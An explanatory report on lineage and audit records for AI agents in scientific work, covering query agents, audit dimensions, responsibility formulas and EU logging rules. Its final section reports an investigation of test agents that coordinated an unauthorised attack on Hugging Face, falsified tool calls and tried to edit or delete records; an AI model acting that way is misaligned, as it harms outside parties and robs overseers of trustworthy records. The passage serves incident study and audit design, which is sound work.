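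The evidence is better for the simulations around the printer. *HPC4MDF* (DeWitt, 2026) describes how Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, another national laboratory, predict the internal structure of large welded parts. Engineers printed ten single lines of metal, called beads, at different speeds and recorded temperatures at three points. They adjusted a detailed simulation until it matched the beads, then used the result to calibrate a faster one. The first step took about 70 hours of computing and the second another 30. They used the calibrated model to make predictions for a test joint, a step towards a hydroelectric turbine part 4.3 metres across.

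This is the problem of note n1 on an industrial scale, because an error in the beads would carry into every later prediction. DeWitt's slides record a robot error on beads 4 and 5. Anyone who doubted those two beads would have to find out which calibrations used them and which predictions used those calibrations, or else repeat 100 hours of computing. The team tracks the steps and data in Damara Tern, the manufacturing site's data platform. This work was at an early stage in February 2026, when DeWitt showed the first simulation the team had uploaded.

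### Asking a running workflow questions

A chemist or a welding engineer may not know how to write provenance queries. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza and colleagues describe an agent they built that turns plain-English questions into queries on records from Flowcept, their capture system, while the workflow is still running.

The records of a large run can fill gigabytes, so their agent gives the model a description of the records rather than putting them all in its prompt. A component called the Context Manager receives each new record and keeps a table of recent tasks, a list of guidelines, and a schema in memory. The schema lists each kind of step with the names of its inputs and outputs, their types, and a few example values. The agent builds the schema from the records themselves, so nobody has to write one.

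When a scientist asks a question, a router determines whether the answer is in the table of recent tasks or in the permanent database. The model uses the question, the schema and the guidelines to write short code that searches the records. Ordinary software runs the code and returns a table, a chart or a summary. The scientist can read and correct the code, which is important because a wrong query can still produce a neat table. The company that hosts the model receives the example values but never the full records. Flowcept also records the agent's calls, so the agent's answers can be traced too.

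A separate tool uses ordinary statistics to mark unusual values as anomalies. Unlike the five printing queries, it can be used before anyone has noticed a fault.

To test the agent, the researchers wrote 20 questions about a small artificial workflow of chained calculations, along with a correct query for each. Half were simple lookups and half needed analysis, such as grouping or averaging. The questions covered the order of steps, the flow of data, where each step ran, and how much computing it used. Five models answered each question three times. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 then scored each generated query from 0 to 1 on whether it would do the same job as the human-written one.

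The GPT judge gave both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 a score of 0.97, while the Claude judge gave GPT-4 0.91 and Claude Opus 4 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two versions of LLaMA 3 did worse, and the smaller LLaMA often invented column names. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so a laboratory would probably get better results with newer ones.

The more lasting result is that a few sentences of guidelines on local conventions raised GPT-4's score more than the full data schema did. A typical guideline specifies which column to use when a question mentions a time range. GPT-4 scored 0.06 when the prompt contained only a role, a description of the table and formatting instructions. Adding example questions and the schema raised the score to 0.56, while adding example questions and guidelines without the schema raised it to 0.92. With everything included, the score was 0.97.

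Lineage depends on the order of steps and the flow of data, and the models had more trouble with questions about these than with questions about machines. Even the harder questions only required searching a table. Souza and colleagues leave following a chain of links through the permanent database, as printing queries 1, 4 and 5 do, for future work. The agent could probably tell the laboratory which note agent A read for S7, but it has not been shown to find everything that depended on n1.

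### Ten questions about ethanol

The researchers then tried the agent on a real chemistry workflow on Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer. The workflow breaks each chemical bond in a molecule in turn and calculates the energy each break needs. They used ethanol, and a scientist asked ten questions during the run.

The agent answered eight questions fully or partly right. It named the strongest bond and supplied the correct unit, which the records didn't contain. For the weakest bond, it gave the right number with the wrong unit and didn't say which bond it was. It failed to draw a chart with the carbon–hydrogen bonds averaged together, although it calculated that average correctly when the scientist asked for it alone.

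In the other failure, the agent was asked how many atoms the parent molecule, ethanol, has, and it answered 81 instead of nine. It had added up the whole column of atom counts, which covered the fragments as well as the parent. Ethanol has eight bonds, and breaking any one of them leaves two fragments with nine atoms between them, so the records contain 9 + 8 × 9 = 81 atoms. Every number the agent used was correct and had a correct source, so a lineage record for the answer would have looked fine. The mistake was easy to catch because any chemist knows the size of ethanol. With an unfamiliar molecule, the scientist would have had to read the code to catch it.

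### Two AgentTrails examples

Wu and colleagues tried AgentTrails, which works from finished logs, on two kinds of scientific task.

The first was a physics problem from SciAgentGym, a benchmark with more than 1,780 scientific tools. The electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom act as tiny magnets, and the atom's energy depends slightly on how they line up. The task was to find the frequency that corresponds to this energy difference in an imaginary hydrogen atom whose electron has spin 3/2 (a real one has 1/2). The log records the calculation as a long list of tool calls. In the reconstructed graph, several quantities, including physical constants and the strengths of the two magnets, feed into one number, the hyperfine constant A. That number feeds into two energy shifts, which give the frequency.

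The graph makes the calculation easy to check by hand. If S and I are the spins of the electron and the proton, and F is their total, the shift for each F is

(A/2) × [F(F + 1) − S(S + 1) − I(I + 1)]

With S = 3/2 and I = 1/2, the shift is 0.75A for F = 2 and −1.25A for F = 1, a difference of 2A, so a 10% error in A would cause a 10% error in the frequency. Comparing the two shifts wouldn't reveal the error, because both are calculated from A. Wu and colleagues found all the benchmark's expected steps in the graph, so the example shows how to inspect a run, but the inspection didn't uncover a mistake.

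The second example used several runs of Discovera, a biology agent, on one task involving two cancer datasets. The best-scoring run was short. It loaded both datasets, kept the genes that passed a statistical cutoff, joined the two lists, removed genes whose activity had changed everywhere, and tested which biological processes the remaining genes had in common. Wu and colleagues merged the graphs of the top three runs by matching similar steps. The lower-scoring runs had extra branches leading away from this path.

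They suggest cutting such detours or changing the prompt to discourage them. That seems worth trying, but three runs of one task can't show that the detours lowered the scores. An agent that is already struggling may also take more detours.

### A neutron instrument and a research agent

*TASCopilot* (2026) presents an assistant for triple-axis neutron scattering, which studies a material by measuring how neutrons change direction and energy as they pass through it. For each result, the system records the software, the computing environment and the version of each tool, and it keeps audit logs. Its developers list this recording as routine, meaning that people regularly use it on real data from the neutron instrument BT-7.

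It also has an evidence graph that connects findings from published papers. Software can propose a link, but the link has to pass a review, and users can filter a search by review status. AgentTrails, by comparison, accepts a model's proposed link if it passes automatic checks on order and type. To measure how well facts are extracted from papers, the developers have a reference set of 33 papers with human verdicts.

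The assistant can run some measurements on the live instrument, but only through one program, and a separate check must approve every point first. It can never change the instrument's limits, zero positions or orientation. A wrong zero would shift every later reading, as the wrong factor in n1 did, so TASCopilot in effect builds in the rule that the GlueX assessment recommends and keeps agents away from calibrations altogether.

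*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) applies lineage tracking to whole research projects. Its system, AFS (Agent for Science), runs projects that take days, dozens of separate agent runs and hundreds of millions of tokens. It stores what would count as an answer, what the agents measured and the verdicts they drew, and the final manuscript must be traceable to all of these. AFS restricts what the model can write, for example by requiring evidence with every verdict, whereas most research agents are only prompted to be rigorous. In 35 projects followed from start to finish, its developers repeatedly saw capable models produce untrustworthy science in the same three ways, and AFS is meant to make these failures impossible.

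Restrictions like these can guarantee that a claim has a link, but not that the linked evidence supports it. Someone would have to check a sample of the verdicts, much as TASCopilot's developers had people judge 33 papers.

### Whether lineage has caught an error

The systems differ most in how close they are to daily use.

| System | What it records | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT | Sensor data, simulations, scores, prompts, responses and decisions for each layer | Its developers, on an imitation of the printing process |
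| The question-answering agent | Nothing new about the science; it searches Flowcept's records and logs its own calls | A scientist, during one chemistry run; Souza and colleagues also report using it for metal printing |
| AgentTrails | Links reconstructed from finished logs | Its developers, on saved runs |
| Damara Tern | Steps and data of printing simulations | Oak Ridge's engineers, starting with a first simulation |
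| TASCopilot | Software, environment and tool versions for each result; reviewed links between findings | Regular use on data from BT-7 |
| AFS | Criteria, evidence and verdicts, linked to the manuscript | Its developers, who report on 35 projects |

In the demonstrations by Souza and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, nobody found an error in a scientific result by following its lineage. The printing queries were based on an assumed error, the physics run had none, and the Discovera comparison revealed inefficient steps. The clearest mistakes were the agent's wrong answers about ethanol, which the researchers caught because they knew the chemistry.

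Lineage may still be useful for finding errors. Developers pick tidy examples for a first paper, and a scientist who fixes a bad input has no reason to publish the fact. But the case for these systems still rests on what they could do, and a fairly cheap experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could use the simulated printer, since they can rerun it. They could corrupt one sensor reading at layer 40, then rerun the print several times with and without the fault to learn which later decisions it usually changes. They could then ask engineers to find the source and the affected layers, giving half of them the lineage graph and the other half ordinary logs.

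## From lineage to responsibility

Suppose the laboratory has the best record it could hope for, including every prompt, the chemist's note on where 4.8 came from, and a copy of the manager's screen at e5. Its client holds a hash that would reveal any later change to the record. The record shows that both readings, 4.8 and 4.6, relied on the factor in n1. With the right factor, 0.04 instead of 0.05, they become 3.84 and 3.68, so S7 should have failed. The client has already sold the batch that S7 came from. Lineage explains how claim c1 went wrong, but the client also wants to know who is responsible for the error.

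### What a verdict has to contain

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the parts of an auditor's verdict, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. A verdict identifies an action, its context, whether the action complied with a rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the laboratory would need for e5 |
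|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The exact claim that the manager approved |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any earlier version that the manager had sent back |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Whatever facts the laboratory's rules for approvals refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The manager, and whoever gave the manager this task |
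| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The client's copy of the hash |

Each of the five dimensions can fail while the others hold, though a failure of integrity undermines them all. The coverage and fidelity scores described earlier measure the first two dimensions, and the four levels of log protection measure the last.

For responsibility, Nian and colleagues measure how much of the chain behind each action the record preserves, from whoever carried it out back to whoever started it. Suppose the laboratory's head of operations set up both agents, and agent B launched the query at e3. The full chains are:

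```
e1   agent A, head of operations
e2   chemist
e3   database, agent B, head of operations
e4   agent B, head of operations
e5   manager
```

A log that records only the immediate actor contains the whole chain for e2 and e5, so its attribution completeness is 2/5, or 0.4. The head of operations is missing from all three incomplete chains. The log identifies only two people, the chemist and the manager, who may have had no say in how the pipeline worked. The gap is realistic, since Nian and colleagues' own program, Aegis, also doesn't capture the full chain of delegation.

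### One missing field

Suppose the entry for e5 contains the manager's name and the time, but not which claim the manager approved. The laboratory has four rules.

| Rule | Verdict without the missing field |
|---|---|
| Every claim needs an approval before it goes to a client | Undecided |
| Nobody may approve a claim that rests on a reading they changed | Undecided |
| Nobody may change a claim after its approval | Undecided |
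| Every reading must have a named author | Decided |

An auditor can settle one rule in four. Nian and colleagues call this fraction, here 0.25, the structural policy decidability rate. The laboratory could log a thousand more model calls without changing the rate, but adding the one field would raise it to 1.

This is a case of Nian and colleagues' general result, mentioned at the start, about rules that depend on information missing from the log. By their definition, a rule is decidable only if the recorded fields of all the relevant steps together include every field the rule needs, so one field missing from all of those entries is enough to leave it undecided. They say the result isn't deep, but it is useful for checking the design of a log, because the laboratory can list the fields its rules need before it records anything.

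The definition is slightly too strict, though. If the manager had personally changed every reading in the database, any approval of a claim based on those readings would break the second rule. An auditor could then reach a verdict without the missing field, even though the definition counts the rule as undecidable.

The result covers only rules that a program can check, such as "The manager must open n1 before approving" when the software logs what the manager opens. Nian and colleagues leave rules like "The manager must consider whether the calibration is plausible" as an open problem. They also haven't yet fully audited a deployed system on all five dimensions.

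### Putting a number on each party's part

Even with all four rules settled, the laboratory may find that several people broke one, or that nobody did. It would still have to divide responsibility for the bad batch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate the shares. They first define a party's causal contribution to a harm:

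contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with the party's decisions neutralised)

The second probability refers to an imagined run in which the party keeps its role, its relevant decisions have no effect, and everything else stays the same as far as that makes sense. A party is a person or organisation. Any contribution by software counts as that of whoever developed, deployed or maintained it.

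Suppose a substandard batch reaches customers, and the probability of this harm was 0.9 given both the technician's error and the manager's approval. It would have been 0.1 without the error, because some other mistake might still have let the batch through, and 0.3 without the approval.

```
technician:  0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
manager:     0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6
```

The contributions add up to 1.4 because either person could have prevented most of the harm alone, so most of it counts toward both people's contributions.

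Hu and colleagues then ask whether each party could have foreseen the harm, judged by what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated. The standard is objective so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. Foreseeability is all or nothing, so it would count equally against a manager who ignored an on-screen warning and one who merely should have known that calibrations drift.

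The shares have to meet three conditions:

- **Proportionality.** A party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not.
- **Completeness.** The individual shares and an institutional share add up to 1.
- **Non-evasion.** A party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen gets more than zero.

### Whether the conditions fix the shares

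If the technician and the manager could both have foreseen the harm, proportionality makes the ratio of their shares 0.8 to 0.6, or 4 to 3. Their shares are then 4k and 3k, and the institution's share is 1 − 7k, where k is greater than 0 and at most 1/7.

| k | Technician | Manager | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Every row meets all three conditions. Hu and colleagues present completeness as the condition that makes the proportions precise, but they define the institution's share as whatever the individuals don't bear, so the total is 1 for any k and the condition rules nothing out. They add that the institution bears the remainder if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to, but this doesn't determine how large the remainder is. The formula therefore determines only how the technician and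 the manager split their part between them. The laboratory could argue for the first row, where it bears nothing, and the two employees could argue for the last.

One fix is to count the laboratory as a contributor. If a second signature on every calibration would have cut the probability of harm to 0.5, the laboratory's contribution is 0.4. Contributions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 then give shares of about 44%, 33% and 22%, with nothing left over.

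Contributions are also a poor measure of responsibility when either of two errors would have been enough on its own. Suppose instead that n1 was right, but the chemist mistyped r2 and somebody else mistyped r3. If either person had typed correctly, S7 would still have passed on the other reading, so both people's contributions and shares of responsibility are zero. Non-evasion doesn't help because it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero, so all the responsibility goes to the institution. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this case better. It averages what each error adds to the probability of harm over every order in which the errors could occur. If that probability is 0.9 with one or both errors and 0.1 with neither, each person's contribution is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

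Another problem is how to treat values that differ between communities. Hu and colleagues allow each party's responsibility to vary across eight dimensions, including law, ethics and professionalism, and let the people who govern the system choose the weights. Suppose the technician scores 0.2 on law and 0.6 on professionalism, and the manager scores 0.4 and 0.2. With equal weights, their shares are 0.4 and 0.3, which is the required ratio of 4 to 3. If the laboratory puts three quarters of the weight on law, the shares become 0.30 and 0.35, and the manager is now more responsible. In this example, any weights that make the manager more responsible also break proportionality.

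The numbers also depend on what "neutralised" means. If the pipeline had no approval step, c1 would have gone straight to the client, the probability of harm would have stayed at 0.9, and the manager's contribution would be zero. The figure of 0.3 assumes that the step existed and the manager withheld approval. To prefer the second comparison, someone has to decide what a manager in that position ought to do with a claim like c1.

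### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues call causal contribution a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. They report preliminary experiments to show that people could estimate it while an agent is still running. They trained monitoring programs on logs from four sets of test tasks: web browsing, customer service, tasks with add-on skills, and command-line work. At each step, a monitor used the run so far to score the risk that the run would fail within a fixed number of steps. The trained monitors did substantially better than random scoring and better than a language model without task-specific training.

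One version sorts partial runs into human-readable states. In the web-browsing tasks, 643 partial runs fell into a state that the researchers describe as a misaligned search query. This state had a risk score of 0.51 and occurred, on average, a quarter of the way through the run. The researchers took it as evidence that a skill's developer had failed to specify where the agent should search. They attributed another state, in which the agent left for an outside search engine, to the platform operator's failure to restrict navigation.

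Early warnings like these could help stop a bad run, but they don't measure anyone's contribution. The monitors predict task failure rather than harm, and they estimate at most the first of the two probabilities in the formula. The researchers didn't rerun anything with a party's decisions neutralised. They interpret a bad search as a sign of a careless developer, but a vague request from the user might explain the same search. In Zhao's tests, described earlier, scrambled dependency graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones, so good prediction is weak evidence about causes.

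The laboratory could estimate a few of its own figures by rerunning e1 with the corrected note and by giving careful reviewers planted false claims to see how many they stop. It could still only guess how the client would have behaved without c1.

### Duties that no data record contains

The older objection to this approach is that responsibility depends on roles and duties, which don't come from the history of the data. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase "many hands" to computing. When many people build and run a system, the person whose act led directly to an accident is often not the person who made the decisions behind it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a combination of software faults, missing safeguards and poor testing.

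Two laboratories could have identical records of e1 to e5 but differ in who is responsible for the calibration. In one, the technician's job is to certify the calibration, while in the other, the technician copies a factor supplied by the instrument's manufacturer, which vouches for it. The technician's act plays the same causal role in both.

Someone who fails to act may be missing from the record. Suppose a quality officer should have checked the calibration in March and forgot. No step in the pipeline belongs to the officer, so tracing c1 backwards would not lead to them. An auditor would find the officer's name in a job description or a schedule.

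People can also assign responsibility with hardly any lineage. Bovens defines accountability as requiring a forum that can question the actor, and he lists four ways to deal with many hands. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or any member on behalf of the group, or each person according to what they did. Only the last needs a detailed record. If the contract makes the laboratory liable for a wrong result, the client can claim against it without knowing which employee or agent made the error. The laboratory would need the lineage afterwards, for example to recover the money from the company that runs agent B. Hu and colleagues' claim that provenance is necessary for responsibility is therefore too strong, though it is much closer to the truth for blame between individuals.

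They accept much of the objection, writing that setting the shares takes human judgement about foreseeability, authority and obligation. They want each party to document its obligations and the limits of its authority before anyone deploys the system. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for the laboratory, because it would record the quality officer's March check alongside the lineage. They also argue that writing down the weights opens disagreements about values to challenge. But a recorded duty binds the quality officer only because an employer, a contract or a law imposes it, and people can still dispute whether the terms were fair.

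### What a full record does to the people in it

Proving that the manager considered the calibration would take a log of every page the manager opened and for how long, and proving where 4.8 came from might take a log of the chemist's keystrokes. An employer that holds such records can use them to set the pace of work, compare staff or build a case for dismissal. Keeping them may also change the work, because a chemist who knows that every correction is recorded may decide to leave a doubtful 4.2 uncorrected.

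Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the data protection principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but haven't tested which of these keep enough evidence for an audit. The laboratory could limit the intrusion by recording what the approval screen contained but not how long the manager looked at it.

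Blame tends to fall on the people who are best documented. The approval at e5 is logged with a name, an account and a time to the second, but the decision to send the manager 200 claims a day may have been made in a meeting with no minutes. An investigator working only from the log would find that the manager approved a false claim, and the head of operations could cite the human check as proof that the system had a safeguard. Hu and colleagues' formula has the same bias if it includes only the parties named in the log. The fairest correction is to record decisions about the pipeline as carefully as decisions within it, including who set the manager's workload and who agreed that one reading above the limit was enough.

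### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

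These duties don't apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed these duties with an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems in listed fields start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

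A laboratory that tests paint is probably in neither group, but one whose agents are a safety component of a regulated product might be in the second group.

Part of the reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament reports that by late October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and was still preparing the rest. Companies therefore have no harmonised standard yet for what a log should contain. The 2024 text lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The list includes the identity of the people who verified a match, and without that kind of field, rules would be undecidable. For other systems the Act doesn't require dependency edges, and in many cases a company could delete its logs after six months. If the calibration error in n1 were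 discovered in the eighth month, a laboratory that had met only the minimum requirements might have no logs left to trace it.

### An investigation with most of the records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Outside investigators have rarely had such a full record of an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

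The investigators' two main records were the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators reconstructed the order of the main events, how the agents divided up the work, and the reasons the agents gave for joining in.

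The investigators also checked the two records against each other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because many had small gaps. The message board served as the full list of events needed to calculate coverage scores.

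Several matters stayed unsettled:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases that METR found were small and easy to spot, but a thorough forgery might leave no sign in the transcript.
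- The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete records and saw none succeed, but could not rule it out.
- A small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere and is missing from the data.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the agents' analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

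The investigators also had to request records from OpenAI because they had no direct access to its systems. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and they substantially revised their account when OpenAI supplied a broader set. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

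METR and OpenAI had agreed beforehand on seven questions about the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work. An inquiry into OpenAI's own responsibility would have to start with those three issues.
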